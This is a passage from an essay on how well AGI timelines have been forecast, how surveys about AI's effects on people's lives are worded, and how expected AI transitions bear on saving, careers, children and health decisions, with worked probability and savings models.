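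Some forecasts also erred in the other direction, by expecting change too soon. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presented a scenario in which AI reached superintelligence in 2027, the team's most likely year, though its median dates were later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Yet by September 2026 Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, compared with $38 billion for the leading company in the scenario. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 was probably too high.

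"Almost everyone" is also a little too strong. In the 2025 survey with a median HLMI date of 2030, forecasters were about right on benchmarks, though they underestimated revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Most forecasters were also right that AI wouldn't yet have a large effect on GDP or employment. Many of the misses have the same cause, the faster trend after 2024, so they aren't independent evidence.

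The 2025 survey suggests caution about moving every AGI date much closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups predicted the year's events about equally well. Those with later dates did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Near-term accuracy can't distinguish between the two groups if they mainly disagree about what comes after the near term. Suppose two forecasters both expect AI to pass every software test in 2032. One expects AGI in 2033. The other expects it in 2052, because they think office work, reliability and everything else will take another 20 years. If AI passes the tests in 2028, both were wrong by four years. If they then move their AGI forecasts four years earlier, to 2029 and 2048, they still disagree by 19 years.

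So the misses are a good reason to bring most dates forward, but how far depends on whether the rest of the path will also go faster than expected. It might, if AI that is good at software can automate AI research. The second forecaster could reply that the one part of the path involving the wider economy has so far gone about as slowly as most people predicted. But the mathematics results are some evidence against this forecaster's view, because many people had expected original discovery to be one of the later steps.

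Another reason not to take the distant dates too literally is that people tend to put AGI about 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked, according to researchers who have studied old predictions. Sarma and colleagues warn that this finding comes from a limited dataset, and the 2022 survey's date of 2060, 38 years away, doesn't fit. But the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 and LEAP's experts in 2026 both gave median dates exactly 24 years ahead. "About 25 years" may partly be how people say that something is likely but not soon.

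### Replacing AGI with concrete questions

Since AGI is hard to define, forecasters could predict specific achievements instead. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) makes such a forecast. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% of the time by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, the best models will succeed at most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030.

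A simple check gives a similar answer. The success rate rose from 60% to 70% in five quarters, which raised the odds of success from 1.5:1 to about 2.3:1. If the odds kept growing at the same pace, they would reach about 11:1, or a 92% success rate, by the start of 2030.

This forecast is much easier to interpret than a date for AGI, and people will be able to check it in a few years. It requires only work of minimally sufficient quality, while LEAP's date of 2050 is for an AI that beats nearly all professionals, so both forecasts could come true. The difference in quality would matter to an employer choosing between a cheap draft and an excellent one.

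Mertens and colleagues also found that AI has mostly improved steadily and across many tasks at once, with little evidence of sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks. If that continues, it is another argument against the single term AGI, because there would be no natural moment at which AI becomes general, and a date for AGI would mainly reflect the threshold someone chose.

Concrete questions, however, can quickly stop being useful. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach their maximum useful score within two years of release. The score on FrontierMath is already 94%, so a long-term forecast about it would be nearly useless, while the 2016 question about human-level AI is still open.

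Concrete questions can also miss the change that people care about. Suppose a government in 2024 had decided that AGI was too vague and planned to act when AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem. The signal would have come in September 2026, with most offices working much as before. Narrow questions also cover only the changes that somebody thought to ask about. A broad definition like LEAP's is clumsy, but an AI can't meet it by excelling in just one area.

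This reply is persuasive for forecasts that look decades ahead, as long as the forecaster spells out the criteria, as LEAP did. It is much weaker for decisions over the next few years, because a company or a ministry can usually name the ability that would affect it.

Forecasters could also combine the two kinds of question. LEAP's experts expected AI to do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, its superforecasters by 2028 and the public by 2037. The institute could ask all of them when they would expect AGI if AI reached that milestone in 2027. Anyone who barely changed their AGI date would have to think that most of the difficulty lies outside software, and could then explain where it lies.

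## Survey questions about how AI will affect people's lives

Surveys also ask people how AI will affect their own lives. To answer, respondents have to assume something about what AI will be able to do. Life with slightly better chatbots would be very different from life alongside a superintelligence, but most surveys don't specify which to imagine.

### Four choices behind each question

Anyone who writes such a question has to decide whose life it is about. The polling company YouGov (2026) asked Americans whether AI's effects on society would be positive or negative, and later asked the same about its effects "on your own life". *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey in which US adults rated their agreement with several similar statements from 1 to 7. Average agreement was 4.39 for "Robots/AIs may be harmful to me personally",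 4.94 for the statement about people in the USA, and 5.07 for the one about future generations. It makes sense to agree more strongly with the statement about people in the USA than with the personal one, because an AI that harms the respondent has also harmed someone in the USA. The lower personal score therefore doesn't have to mean that people feel specially protected.

Survey designers also choose what period to ask about. The Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) asked about the next 20 years. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2024) asked experts about life in 2040. YouGov named no period, so one person may have answered about next year and another about their old age.

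Survey designers must also decide which stage of AI to assume and whether to state it. In their 2012–13 poll, Müller and Bostrom told experts to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist at some point, and asked how good or bad it would be for humanity in the long run. YouGov and Pew asked about "AI", leaving the stage to respondents' interpretation.

In its eighth wave, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked about AI's overall impact on the United States over 20 years, without specifying a stage of AI development. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the tenth wave, which asked panelists to assume a particular speed of AI progress up to 2030 and then forecast outcomes such as life expectancy.

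| Survey | Whose life | Period | Stage of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Respondent's own; society | None | Left to the respondent |
| Gottfried and colleagues (Pew) | Respondent's own; society | 20 years | Left to the respondent |
| Bullock and colleagues | Respondent's own; Americans; future generations | None | Left to the respondent |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | Individuals and society | Until 2040 | Left to the respondent |
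| LEAP, eighth wave | Americans | 20 years | Left to the respondent |
| LEAP, tenth wave | Americans; people worldwide | Various years up to 2100 | Slow or rapid progress by 2030 |
| Müller and Bostrom | Humanity | The long run | HLMI |

### One question, several futures

The main open question in Elon University's canvassing of experts didn't specify a stage of AI, but some of the experts explained what they were assuming. The question included the words "how will life have changed by 2040?", and 166 of the 328 participants answered it in writing. They weren't a random sample, so their answers can't show what experts in general believe. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center, a large share of those who answered briefly mentioned great gains and then wrote mostly about their worries.

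Seth Herd, a cognitive neuroscientist who works on AI alignment, expected self-improving AGI within three to 15 years and thought progress would have to be astonishingly slow for it to take until 2040. Herd nevertheless chose to answer as if AGI would not exist by 2040. The answer, in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Losses and Gains*, predicted that narrow AI would eliminate an immense number of jobs but otherwise be enormously beneficial. It describes a future Herd didn't expect, so counting it as a forecast of life in 2040 would be a mistake.

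Others made different assumptions. Klaus Bruhn Jensen, a professor of communications, expected changes about as large as those the internet brought between the 1990s and the 2020s. Axel Bruns, a professor of digital media, called the idea of superintelligent AGI that could destroy humanity "a convenient fiction" and accused AI companies of promoting it for publicity. We know what these three assumed only because they wrote essays, since we couldn't have inferred it from a survey answer of "mostly positive" or "mostly negative".

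A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose Ines and Omar both think their lives have a 60% chance of getting better if AGI doesn't arrive, 50% if AGI arrives but superintelligence doesn't, and 30% if superintelligence arrives. They disagree only about which of these will happen.

| | No AGI | AGI only | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a better life, according to both | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
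| Ines's probability for each stage | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Omar's probability for each stage | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

To get each person's overall answer, multiply the chance of a better life at each stage by the probability of that stage, and add up the results:

Ines: 0.80 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.57

Omar: 0.10 × 0.6 + 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 0.3 = 0.39

Ines and Omar disagree only about AI timelines, but if a pollster asks whether AI will make their lives better, Ines will say yes and Omar will say no. A newspaper would then report that Ines is an optimist about AI and Omar a pessimist.

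People can also give the same answer for opposite reasons. Lena has Omar's timeline but thinks more advanced AI would be better for her, with chances of 30%, 50% and 65% at the three stages. Her overall answer is 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.65 = 57%, the same as Ines's. If both learned that superintelligence would never arrive, Ines's answer would rise slightly, to 58%, and Lena's would fall to 45%.

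This also makes trends hard to interpret. Suppose the mathematics results of 2026 led Ines to move ten percentage points from "no AGI" to "superintelligence". Her answer would fall by three points, and she would seem slightly less positive about AI, even though her opinion of each stage had not changed.

### What Americans expect for themselves

YouGov surveyed 1,099 adult citizens between March 31 and April 2, 2026. Gottfried and colleagues surveyed 5,119 adults in February. The table combines the "very" and "somewhat" responses.

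| Expected effect | Own life, YouGov | Own life, Pew | Society, YouGov | Society, Pew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 31% | 23% | 31% | 16% |
| Negative | 28% | 31% | 46% | 40% |
| Neither (YouGov) or equally both (Pew) | 28% | 27% | 17% | 31% |
| Not sure | 12% | 19% | 8% | 13% |

The two surveys differ on whether more Americans are hopeful or fearful for themselves. Optimists were slightly ahead in YouGov's survey, while pessimists led by eight points in Pew's, about six weeks earlier. Pew asked about the next 20 years, so some respondents may have pictured much more advanced AI. But the surveys also offered different middle answers and used different samples, and nobody can tell from the published results which of these differences mattered.

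Both surveys found more pessimism about society than about people's own lives. YouGov also found that 61% of respondents thought AI would affect society a lot, but only 19% thought it would affect their own lives a lot. Answers about jobs followed a similar pattern, with 64% expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, 41% of workers expecting it to reduce the number in their own industry, and 36% of workers at least somewhat concerned about their own job, hours or pay.

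These answers don't strictly contradict each other. A country can lose many jobs while most people keep theirs, and AI could change society through politics or the news without touching someone's daily routine. But if AI affects society a lot, it will presumably do so partly by affecting many people, including some who expect little change for themselves.

YouGov's survey contains an unusually good clue to what kind of AI people were imagining. It asked respondents to compare AI with professionals at 15 tasks chosen at random from a longer list, both now and a decade from now. The table gives the share who said AI was, or would be, better than the professionals.

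| Task | Now | In a decade |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |
| Performing surgery | 14% | 21% |
| Running a business | 12% | 14% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 10% | 13% |

YouGov's respondents expected little progress in AI. For every task on the list, fewer than half expected AI to outperform professionals within ten years. An AI that was still worse than human translators, programmers and doctors in 2036 wouldn't be AGI by any of the demanding definitions, so most respondents were probably judging how something like today's AI would affect their lives. Their answers might change a great deal if they came to expect AGI within a decade, but the survey doesn't show in which direction.

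Younger adults were more pessimistic in Pew's February survey. Among those under 30, 37% expected AI to have a negative effect on them personally, compared with 28% of those aged 50 or over. One possible reason is that the 20 years in question include most of the time when a 25-year-old is likely to build a career and a family, but may be the rest of a 70-year-old's life. This can't be the whole explanation, because the age gap was slightly larger when people were asked about AI's effect on society (48% against 37%).

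Opinion has since become more negative. In August, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reported that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and that concern was rising among young adults. Pew then surveyed 5,273 adults in October. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reported that the share who think AI is moving too fast had risen from 63% in February. It also reported a sharp rise in the share who expect AI to harm the environment and school education over the next 20 years.

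Shorter AGI timelines after a year of startling results might explain some of the worry about speed. They are a poor explanation for the other two changes, since data centres use electricity and pupils use chatbots for homework whether or not AGI is coming.

### What Swedes expect, and when

*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025), a Swedish study, came closer to finding out which stages people have in mind. Between June and October 2024, 1,026 adults from a random sample of 4,046 took part, online or on paper. They said whether AI would lead to each of six developments and, if so, when.

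Far more respondents expected very significant medical advances (82.6%) than any other change, and most of those who did expected them within ten years. Respondents were much more divided about the other changes: 40.9% expected a very large rise in unemployment, 40.3% a very large improvement in living standards, and 38.7% a very large deterioration of democracy.

The other two developments were stages of AI. Only 28.4% expected computers or robots that could do "all types of jobs as well as humans", but 33.9% expected "superintelligent machines that become impossible for humans to control". In the usual three-step picture, superintelligence comes after human-level AI, so it shouldn't be more likely.

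| Share expecting it | AI that does every job | Uncontrollable superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 13.1% | 9.5% |
| Within 20 years | 22.9% | 23.2% |
| Ever | 28.4% | 33.9% |

The order is as expected for the first ten years and reverses only later. Respondents may also have had a sensible reason for the reversal, since "all types of jobs" includes roofing, and a machine could outthink everyone on Earth and still be unable to fix a roof. Fors Connolly and colleagues note that their question resembles the one about the full automation of labour (FAOL) in Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers. Those researchers gave much later dates for FAOL than for the question about tasks, so the wording may have made the Swedes more sceptical too.

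The superintelligence question has a different problem because it combines two predictions. Someone who is sure that superintelligence is coming but thinks people will control it has to answer that AI "will not lead to" uncontrolled superintelligence. If respondents took the question literally, at least 33.9% expected superintelligence of some kind, and the share could have been much higher.

Fors Connolly and colleagues also grouped respondents who gave similar answers. In the largest group (47% of respondents), about 11% expected uncontrollable superintelligence and 60% expected much better living standards. In the next largest (42%), 65% expected uncontrollable superintelligence and 30% expected much better living standards. The remaining 11% doubted that AI would do much.

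So the people who expected the most advanced AI were also the gloomier ones about living standards, as in Omar's case.

A generally dark view of AI, rather than beliefs about timelines, could explain all of the gloomier group's answers. The question about superintelligence already included the loss of control, and this group also expected mass unemployment and the decline of democracy.

### LEAP on the next 20 years

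LEAP's eighth wave asked not only about AI's overall impact but also about its effect on particular abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these shares:

| Prediction for the next 20 years | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's overall impact will be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| People will get better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| People will get worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

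Among experts, 58.3% expected people to get better at making difficult decisions. Among the public, 36.9% expected people to get better at it and 39% expected them to get worse.

At least a quarter of the experts must have predicted both a positive overall impact and worse relationships, because the two shares add up to 126%. They presumably think gains elsewhere will outweigh the loss. Someone who cares more about friends and family than problem-solving could accept all their specific predictions and still conclude that life will get worse.

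The public's 42% is surprisingly high. The Next Web (2026) cites a 2024 Pew survey in which only 17% of the public, but 56% of AI experts, expected AI to have a positive impact on the country over 20 years. The experts in the two surveys gave almost the same answer, while the public figures are 25 points apart. Americans haven't become that much more optimistic since 2024, as Pew's figure for society was only 16% in February 2026. A likelier reason is that LEAP's public panel consists largely of especially engaged people who had taken part in earlier research. Weighting can make the panel match the country in age or education, but it doesn't correct for its members' greater interest in forecasting.

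LEAP's question has the same ambiguity as Pew's. Going by the AGI dates the panel gave in the same wave, the typical expert saw roughly a one-in-three chance of AGI within the 20 years. The 57.5% therefore covers both futures with AGI and futures without it, which the typical expert thought more likely. Since the same people answered both questions, the institute could check whether those who gave earlier AGI dates expect a better or a worse outcome.

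The panel also forecast how large AI's impact would be by 2040, using the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at Level 7 (technology of the decade), electricity at Level 8 (the century), agriculture at Level 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at Level 10 (the epoch). On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching Level 8, 24% for Level 9 and 11% for Level 10. Superforecasters gave nearly the same figures.

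We learn more from this question about the stage of AI a respondent imagines than we do from a question about good and bad effects. A person who chooses Level 8 is thinking of something comparable to electricity, and a person who chooses Level 10 is surely thinking of something beyond today's AI. But the question about good and bad effects is still needed, because a Level 10 technology could be wonderful or could kill everyone.

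LEAP had asked the same question in the summer of 2025. Among people who took part both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, but only from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. Individual forecasts often moved more than the averages, with 15% of participants raising theirs by more than one level and 11% lowering theirs by more than one.

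### Questions that name the stage

The oldest surveys of expert opinion on AI's impact specified the stage of AI more clearly than most of today's polls do. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, and respondents put the chance that it would be bad or extremely bad for humanity at about one in three. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 68% of AI researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of that 68% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

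However, what respondents expect for "humanity" in "the long run" can differ greatly from what they expect for their own lives. A 65-year-old researcher who expected HLMI in 2060 could have predicted a golden age for humanity and no benefit for themselves.

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute published an online survey to accompany a book by the physicist Max Tegmark. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) presents answers from the first 14,866 people to take it. They had chosen to take part, so they were probably far more interested in AI than most people. One question was "Do you want there to be superintelligent AI". Tegmark deliberately asked about wishes, arguing that people should decide what future they want instead of passively asking what will happen. The answers can't serve as forecasts, since someone may want superintelligence and doubt that it will ever exist.

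In LEAP's tenth wave, in June and July 2026, respondents forecast concrete measures of people's lives under stated levels of AI progress. US life expectancy is now about 79. The median expert predicted that it would reach 85 by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 was slow, and 95 if it was rapid. For tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, which together killed about 2.5 million people in 2023, the forecast was 1.65 million deaths in 2050 with slow progress and 500,000 with rapid progress.

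The expected effects also differ between advanced and developing economies. With rapid AI progress, experts expected advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, more than double their recent rate of about 2%. They expected developing economies to grow by close to 6%, no faster than in the 2000s. Some panelists feared that AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and deprive developing countries of their usual route out of poverty.

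The forecasts showed little change in happiness, whether AI progress was slow or rapid. The world's average life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 5.44 in 2025, and most of the median forecasts for 2040 were between 5.5 and 5.6. Panelists noted that the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic had barely changed the score. Those events are decent evidence about ordinary shocks, but neither is much like the arrival of AGI. The measure also doesn't account for how long people live. If everyone lived ten years longer and rated each year the same as before, the score wouldn't change, though most people would consider themselves better off.

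Naming the stage still left some ambiguity, because panelists had to suppose a speed of progress only up to 2030. In the slow case, AGI could still arrive in 2045 and transform medicine long before 2100, so the ten-year gap in life expectancy doesn't measure the difference between a world with AGI and one without it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) rightly describes a similar design in the ninth wave as a way to *partially* identify the extra risk from rapid progress.

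### The dispute over "slow progress"

A question can also rest on too many assumptions. LEAP's first wave, in 2025, described three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each as the best match for what had happened. On average, experts predicted 23% for rapid and 28% for slow. The institute's report at first presented the 23% as the chance that the world would be closest to the rapid scenario.

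In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a blogger called titotal objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. A politician who is sure to get 55% of the vote has a 100% chance of winning. Suppose, using numbers from one of titotal's examples, that an expert sees a 23% chance of rapid progress, and thinks 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% will choose it if progress isn't. The expert should then predict a share of 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%, which is well above their real estimate of 23%.

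Many panelists probably didn't do this calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. So nobody knows whether the 23% is a predicted share of votes, a probability or a mixture of the two.

The institute corrected the report, which now gives the figure as the percentage of panelists who will choose "rapid". It defended the question itself, arguing that someone can count the votes in 2030 and score the forecasts, whereas people may never agree on how rapid progress really was. This is a fair defence, but titotal's proposal would keep that advantage by asking people directly for their probability of each scenario and asking separately about the panel's votes.

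Yarrow Bouchard, who had noticed the problem first, also objected in a comment on titotal's post that even the "slow" scenario included a lot of progress, and that the question had no option for less. In that scenario, household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, and AI could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person eight hours. Bouchard put the chance of such abilities by the end of 2030 at well under 0.1%. A member of the institute's team replied that the phrase "best matching" covers slower worlds too, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true.

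Recent progress counts against Bouchard's estimate. GPT-6 Astra can already complete software tasks of about 12 hours with a 50% success rate, so the programming part of the "slow" scenario has more or less arrived four years early, though the robotics part is still in doubt. But the criticism of the question doesn't depend on who was right about AI. Respondents who expected almost no progress had to choose "slow", so a reader would have wrongly concluded that they expected robots that load dishwashers.

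A survey question can reasonably suppose an unlikely stage of AI, as long as nobody mistakes the answer for a forecast. Suppose Tom thinks AGI has only a 2% chance of arriving in his lifetime, and that his chance of a better life is 50% if it arrives and 60% if it doesn't. If he is asked "Will AGI make your life better?", his answer will be recorded as undecided. His overall chance of a better life is 0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 60%, or 59.8%, so the possibility of AGI barely changes how he expects his life to go.

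People imagine unusual worlds when a survey question asks them to suppose something they find very unlikely. A respondent who doubts that AGI will arrive by 2030 may picture a secret military project, because they can't see how else it could happen so soon. A respondent who expects AGI by 2030 will picture today's companies carrying on as they are. The two are then answering the same conditional question about quite different kinds of AGI.

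### Testing the wording

A split-sample experiment, in which researchers give different versions of a question to randomly chosen halves of a sample, could show how much the supposed stage matters. Most such experiments on AI have concerned dates and risks, including Grace and colleagues' separate questions about HLMI and FAOL. In an earlier study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples of other unlikely events.

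Very few surveys seem to have run experiments that vary the stage of AI, or its arrival date, in a question about people's own lives, and none of the surveys described here did. LEAP's tenth wave comes closest, but its panelists forecast national and global averages rather than effects on their own lives.

For such an experiment, researchers could ask half the respondents to suppose that by 2035 AI can do almost any office job as well as a skilled person, and the other half to suppose that AI in 2035 is only a little better than it is now. Plain descriptions like these would work better than the term "AGI", which many people don't know and experts define in different ways. The experiment wouldn't be expensive. With a sample the size of YouGov's, each half would have about 550 people, and chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about six points, compared with the 18-point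 gap between Ines and Omar.

If the two halves gave similar answers, pollsters could keep asking about "AI" without naming a stage and lose little. If the answers differed by ten or twenty points, such questions would be measuring people's timelines as well as their hopes and fears, and pollsters would need to ask about both.

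## Personal decisions that depend on the assumed transition

People can answer a survey about AI without having a particular future in mind, but it's harder to decide how much to pay into a pension that way. The decision usually depends mainly on how much money a person will need in old age. Anyone who expects the transition within their lifetime also has to ask whether money will still matter when they are old, and whether they will be alive to spend it. These questions also concern people without extreme views, since the dates LEAP's experts gave imply about an even chance of AGI by 2057, when someone who is now 35 will be 66.

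### Four futures

People who discuss these decisions tend to consider four outcomes. AI might change little, perhaps no more than the internet did. It might make nearly everyone rich. It might take people's jobs while they still need money to live, or it might kill everyone. The table shows how much difference a few choices would make in each case.

| Choice | Little changes | Abundance | Job loss | Catastrophe |
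|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving for retirement | The usual difference | Very little | A great deal | None |
| Choosing work that AI can't easily do | Some | Very little | A great deal | None |
| Having a child now, not in ten years | A lot, because fertility falls with age | Less, if medicine extends fertility | A lot, because money may be short later | The child may have only a few years |
| Avoiding fatal accidents | The usual difference | Far more than usual, if people live much longer | The usual difference | Only the years before the catastrophe |

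The most important future to plan for depends on the decision. Savings help most if people lose their jobs, while avoiding accidents matters most if medicine lets people live for centuries.

Abundance might come only after years of unemployment, and the length of that period depends partly on the gap between AGI and superintelligence. A young doctor in India took this into account in *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, a discussion from around 2022 on a forum where many members worry about AI. The doctor expected mass unemployment to last only a few years before superhuman AI arrived, so existing savings would probably be enough. But the doctor thought India might not be able to afford a basic income, and hoped to become a citizen of a richer country within seven years.

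### How much to save

One proposal from an online forum is to estimate the chance that transformative AI won't arrive before retirement and save that percentage of the normal amount. Someone who puts the chance at 50% would save half the normal amount. A simple model can test this rule.

Suppose a person earns 1 during their working life, saves a share s, and lives on the savings in retirement. Savings earn no interest. Utility is logarithmic, which means that every doubling of spending adds the same amount of satisfaction, so money matters more to people who have little. With probability p, the person retires before transformative AI arrives. Otherwise the savings are useless, because everyone is either rich or dead. The person chooses s to maximise:

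ln(1 − s) + p × ln(s)

Saving slightly more costs 1/(1 − s) in satisfaction now and brings an expected p/s later. These are equal at the best level of saving, so:

s = p/(1 + p)

| p | Rule: share of the normal amount | Model: share of income | Model: share of the normal amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 44% | 89% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 67% |
| 20% | 20% | 17% | 33% |

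At p = 50%, the best amount to save is two-thirds of normal, while the rule gives half. Someone who followed the rule would save 25% of their income and have three times as much to spend during working life as in retirement. An extra pound would therefore be worth three times as much in retirement, which more than makes up for the 50% chance that it will be useless.

Few people normally save half their income, and the rule is more accurate with realistic numbers. If retirement is a quarter as long as working life, the normal amount to save is 20% of income. At p = 50%, the best amount is 11% of income, or 56% of normal, which is close to the rule's answer.

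A bigger problem is that the rule treats every future with transformative AI as one in which savings don't matter. Suppose someone sees a 50% chance of an ordinary retirement, a 20% chance of job loss while money still matters, and a 30% chance of abundance or catastrophe. Savings then have a 70% chance of mattering, and the original model gives 82% of the normal amount. If the person lost their job early and the savings had to last twice as long, that future would count double, raising the 70% to 50% + 2 × 20% = 90% and the best amount to 95% of normal. So a person can be fairly sure that AI will transform the economy and still have reason to save about the normal amount.

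In the model, high returns don't change the best amount to save, though some people argue for saving *more* than usual because shares in AI companies could rise enormously during the transition. If savings grow tenfold, each saved pound buys ten times as much, but the saver is also ten times richer, so each extra purchase is worth only a tenth as much to them. High returns give someone who also expects a basic income a better reason to save, because a tenfold gain on a small investment wouldn't make that person ten times richer.

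AI shares can also serve as insurance against losing a job to AI, because they would probably do well if that happened. But they could do badly if AI disappoints, and the owner would then need the money for an ordinary retirement, so it would be unwise to hold nothing else.

### Spend now, wait, or plan for an ordinary life

*Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI*, a forum post by a researcher who expects AGI within a decade, recommends taking the family trip to Italy now. The researcher argues that if AGI goes well, people will be so rich by 2040 that the money they saved by staying home will add little to their lives, and if it goes badly, they may be dead. The post concludes that people in their 30s or younger will usually do better to spend a dollar today than to save it until after 2050.

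This argument leaves out the two futures in which savings matter most. In the first, AGI comes after 2037 or never. The researcher puts the chance of AGI before then at more than 80%, which leaves a chance of up to 20% that it doesn't arrive in time, and at p = 20% the model still gives a third of the normal amount. In the second, AGI arrives and human labour loses its value. One commenter recommended building up capital before that happens, especially outside the United States, where governments may have no major AI companies to tax. The researcher replied that most readers wouldn't have time to save enough to live on for the rest of their lives, but endorsed an emergency fund. The commenter answered that savings which eventually run out would still support a person for longer.

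The opposite advice is to plan for the futures in which one's choices matter. If everyone ends up rich or dead, a well-funded pension makes no difference, so a person might as well save as though AI will change little. The doctor in India reasoned similarly, planning for a slow arrival of AGI with long unemployment while considering that outcome less likely than not.

This argument is right about where saving helps, but it leaves out what the saver gives up. In all four futures, the saver loses the chance to spend that money on something enjoyable now. In the model, a person with p = 50% who planned only for an ordinary retirement would save 50% of their income, when the best amount is 33%.

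A third approach is to keep options open. In the discussion of timelines, one participant suggested that someone whose forecast for AGI runs from 10 to 200 years, with a peak at 20, shouldn't do anything unusual yet. They should switch from long-term saving to spending only when they see strong signs that AGI is five to ten years away. This is sensible if the signs come early enough, but the mathematics results of 2026 arrived decades before the typical AI researcher expected them. Switching can also cost money. Early withdrawals from US retirement accounts, for example, generally incur a 10% penalty, though that is a small loss compared with reaching old age without a pension.

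Some choices hardly require a forecast. *Eleven Practical Ways* also recommends spending more time with elderly relatives, since they may die before new medicine can help them, and this is good advice in all four futures.

### Careers

Career choice matters most if AI takes some jobs well before others. The doctor in India planned to avoid radiology because AI was getting better at interpreting images, and surgery because robotics was improving. Psychiatry looked safer because patients value human contact. The doctor also ruled out training that takes more than ten years. *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* predicts that jobs that depend on human relationships will be the hardest to automate. People on other forums suggest plumbing and construction.

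A psychiatrist's job is safe only if patients keep preferring humans even when an AI is cheaper and better, and a plumber's is safe only while robots remain clumsy. Pay in both jobs could also fall if people who lose office jobs retrain and compete for the work.

Long training is risky even if nobody knows which jobs will go first. Suppose AI has a 5% chance each year of taking over a given occupation. Someone who starts eight years of training for it has a 66% chance of finishing before that happens (0.95^8), and a 40% chance of finishing and then practising for ten years (0.95^18). They might still do better with the longer training than with a shorter course if the jobs they could get sooner are just as exposed to AI, especially if they would enjoy the longer training.

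### Children and health

*Eleven Practical Ways* advises women not to rush into having children, because the researcher expects that in the 2030s having a child in one's 40s will be about as routine as having one in one's 30s is today. This is probably the riskiest advice in the post. A woman who waits until 44 may never have a child if the expected medical progress doesn't happen, while a woman who has one at 34 loses little even if it does. Not having the right partner is a good reason to wait, but a forecast of medical progress is a weak reason for someone who is otherwise ready.

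The doctor in India intended to marry and have children despite thinking a catastrophe would probably kill the children before they grew up, reasoning that a short life can still be worth living. Others on these forums have decided against children because they don't want them to die young or because they fear a future of terrible suffering. People with identical timelines can reach different decisions, depending on whether they think it is good to create a happy life that may soon end.

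People who expect the transition have drawn opposite conclusions about health. *Eleven Practical Ways* recommends avoiding motorcycles, heavy drinking and other dangers, because anyone who dies young might lose a very long life. Accidents, suicide and homicide account for about 58% of the risk of death among Americans aged 15 to 44. Suppose a 35-year-old would normally live another 45 years but has a 10% chance of living another 500. Their expected remaining life is 0.9 × 45 + 0.1 × 500, or about 90 years, so a fatal accident takes away about twice as many expected years as it otherwise would.

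A participant in *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?* had stopped worrying about dying from COVID-19 or in a car crash, and about long-term health in general. That makes more sense for someone who expects a catastrophe soon. But the participant still found that eating too much unhealthy food made them feel worse physically and mentally. Many healthy habits would therefore be worth keeping for their short-term benefits alone.

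*Eleven Practical Ways* goes further and tells patients to interpret a doctor's "never" as "not for 5-20 years". It predicts that most paralysed people who are middle-aged or younger will walk again. This timetable is a hope and has not been established, since even a superintelligence might have to wait for trials. A patient who postpones a useful operation while waiting for a cure could lose many good years.

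### When people now alive might want superintelligence

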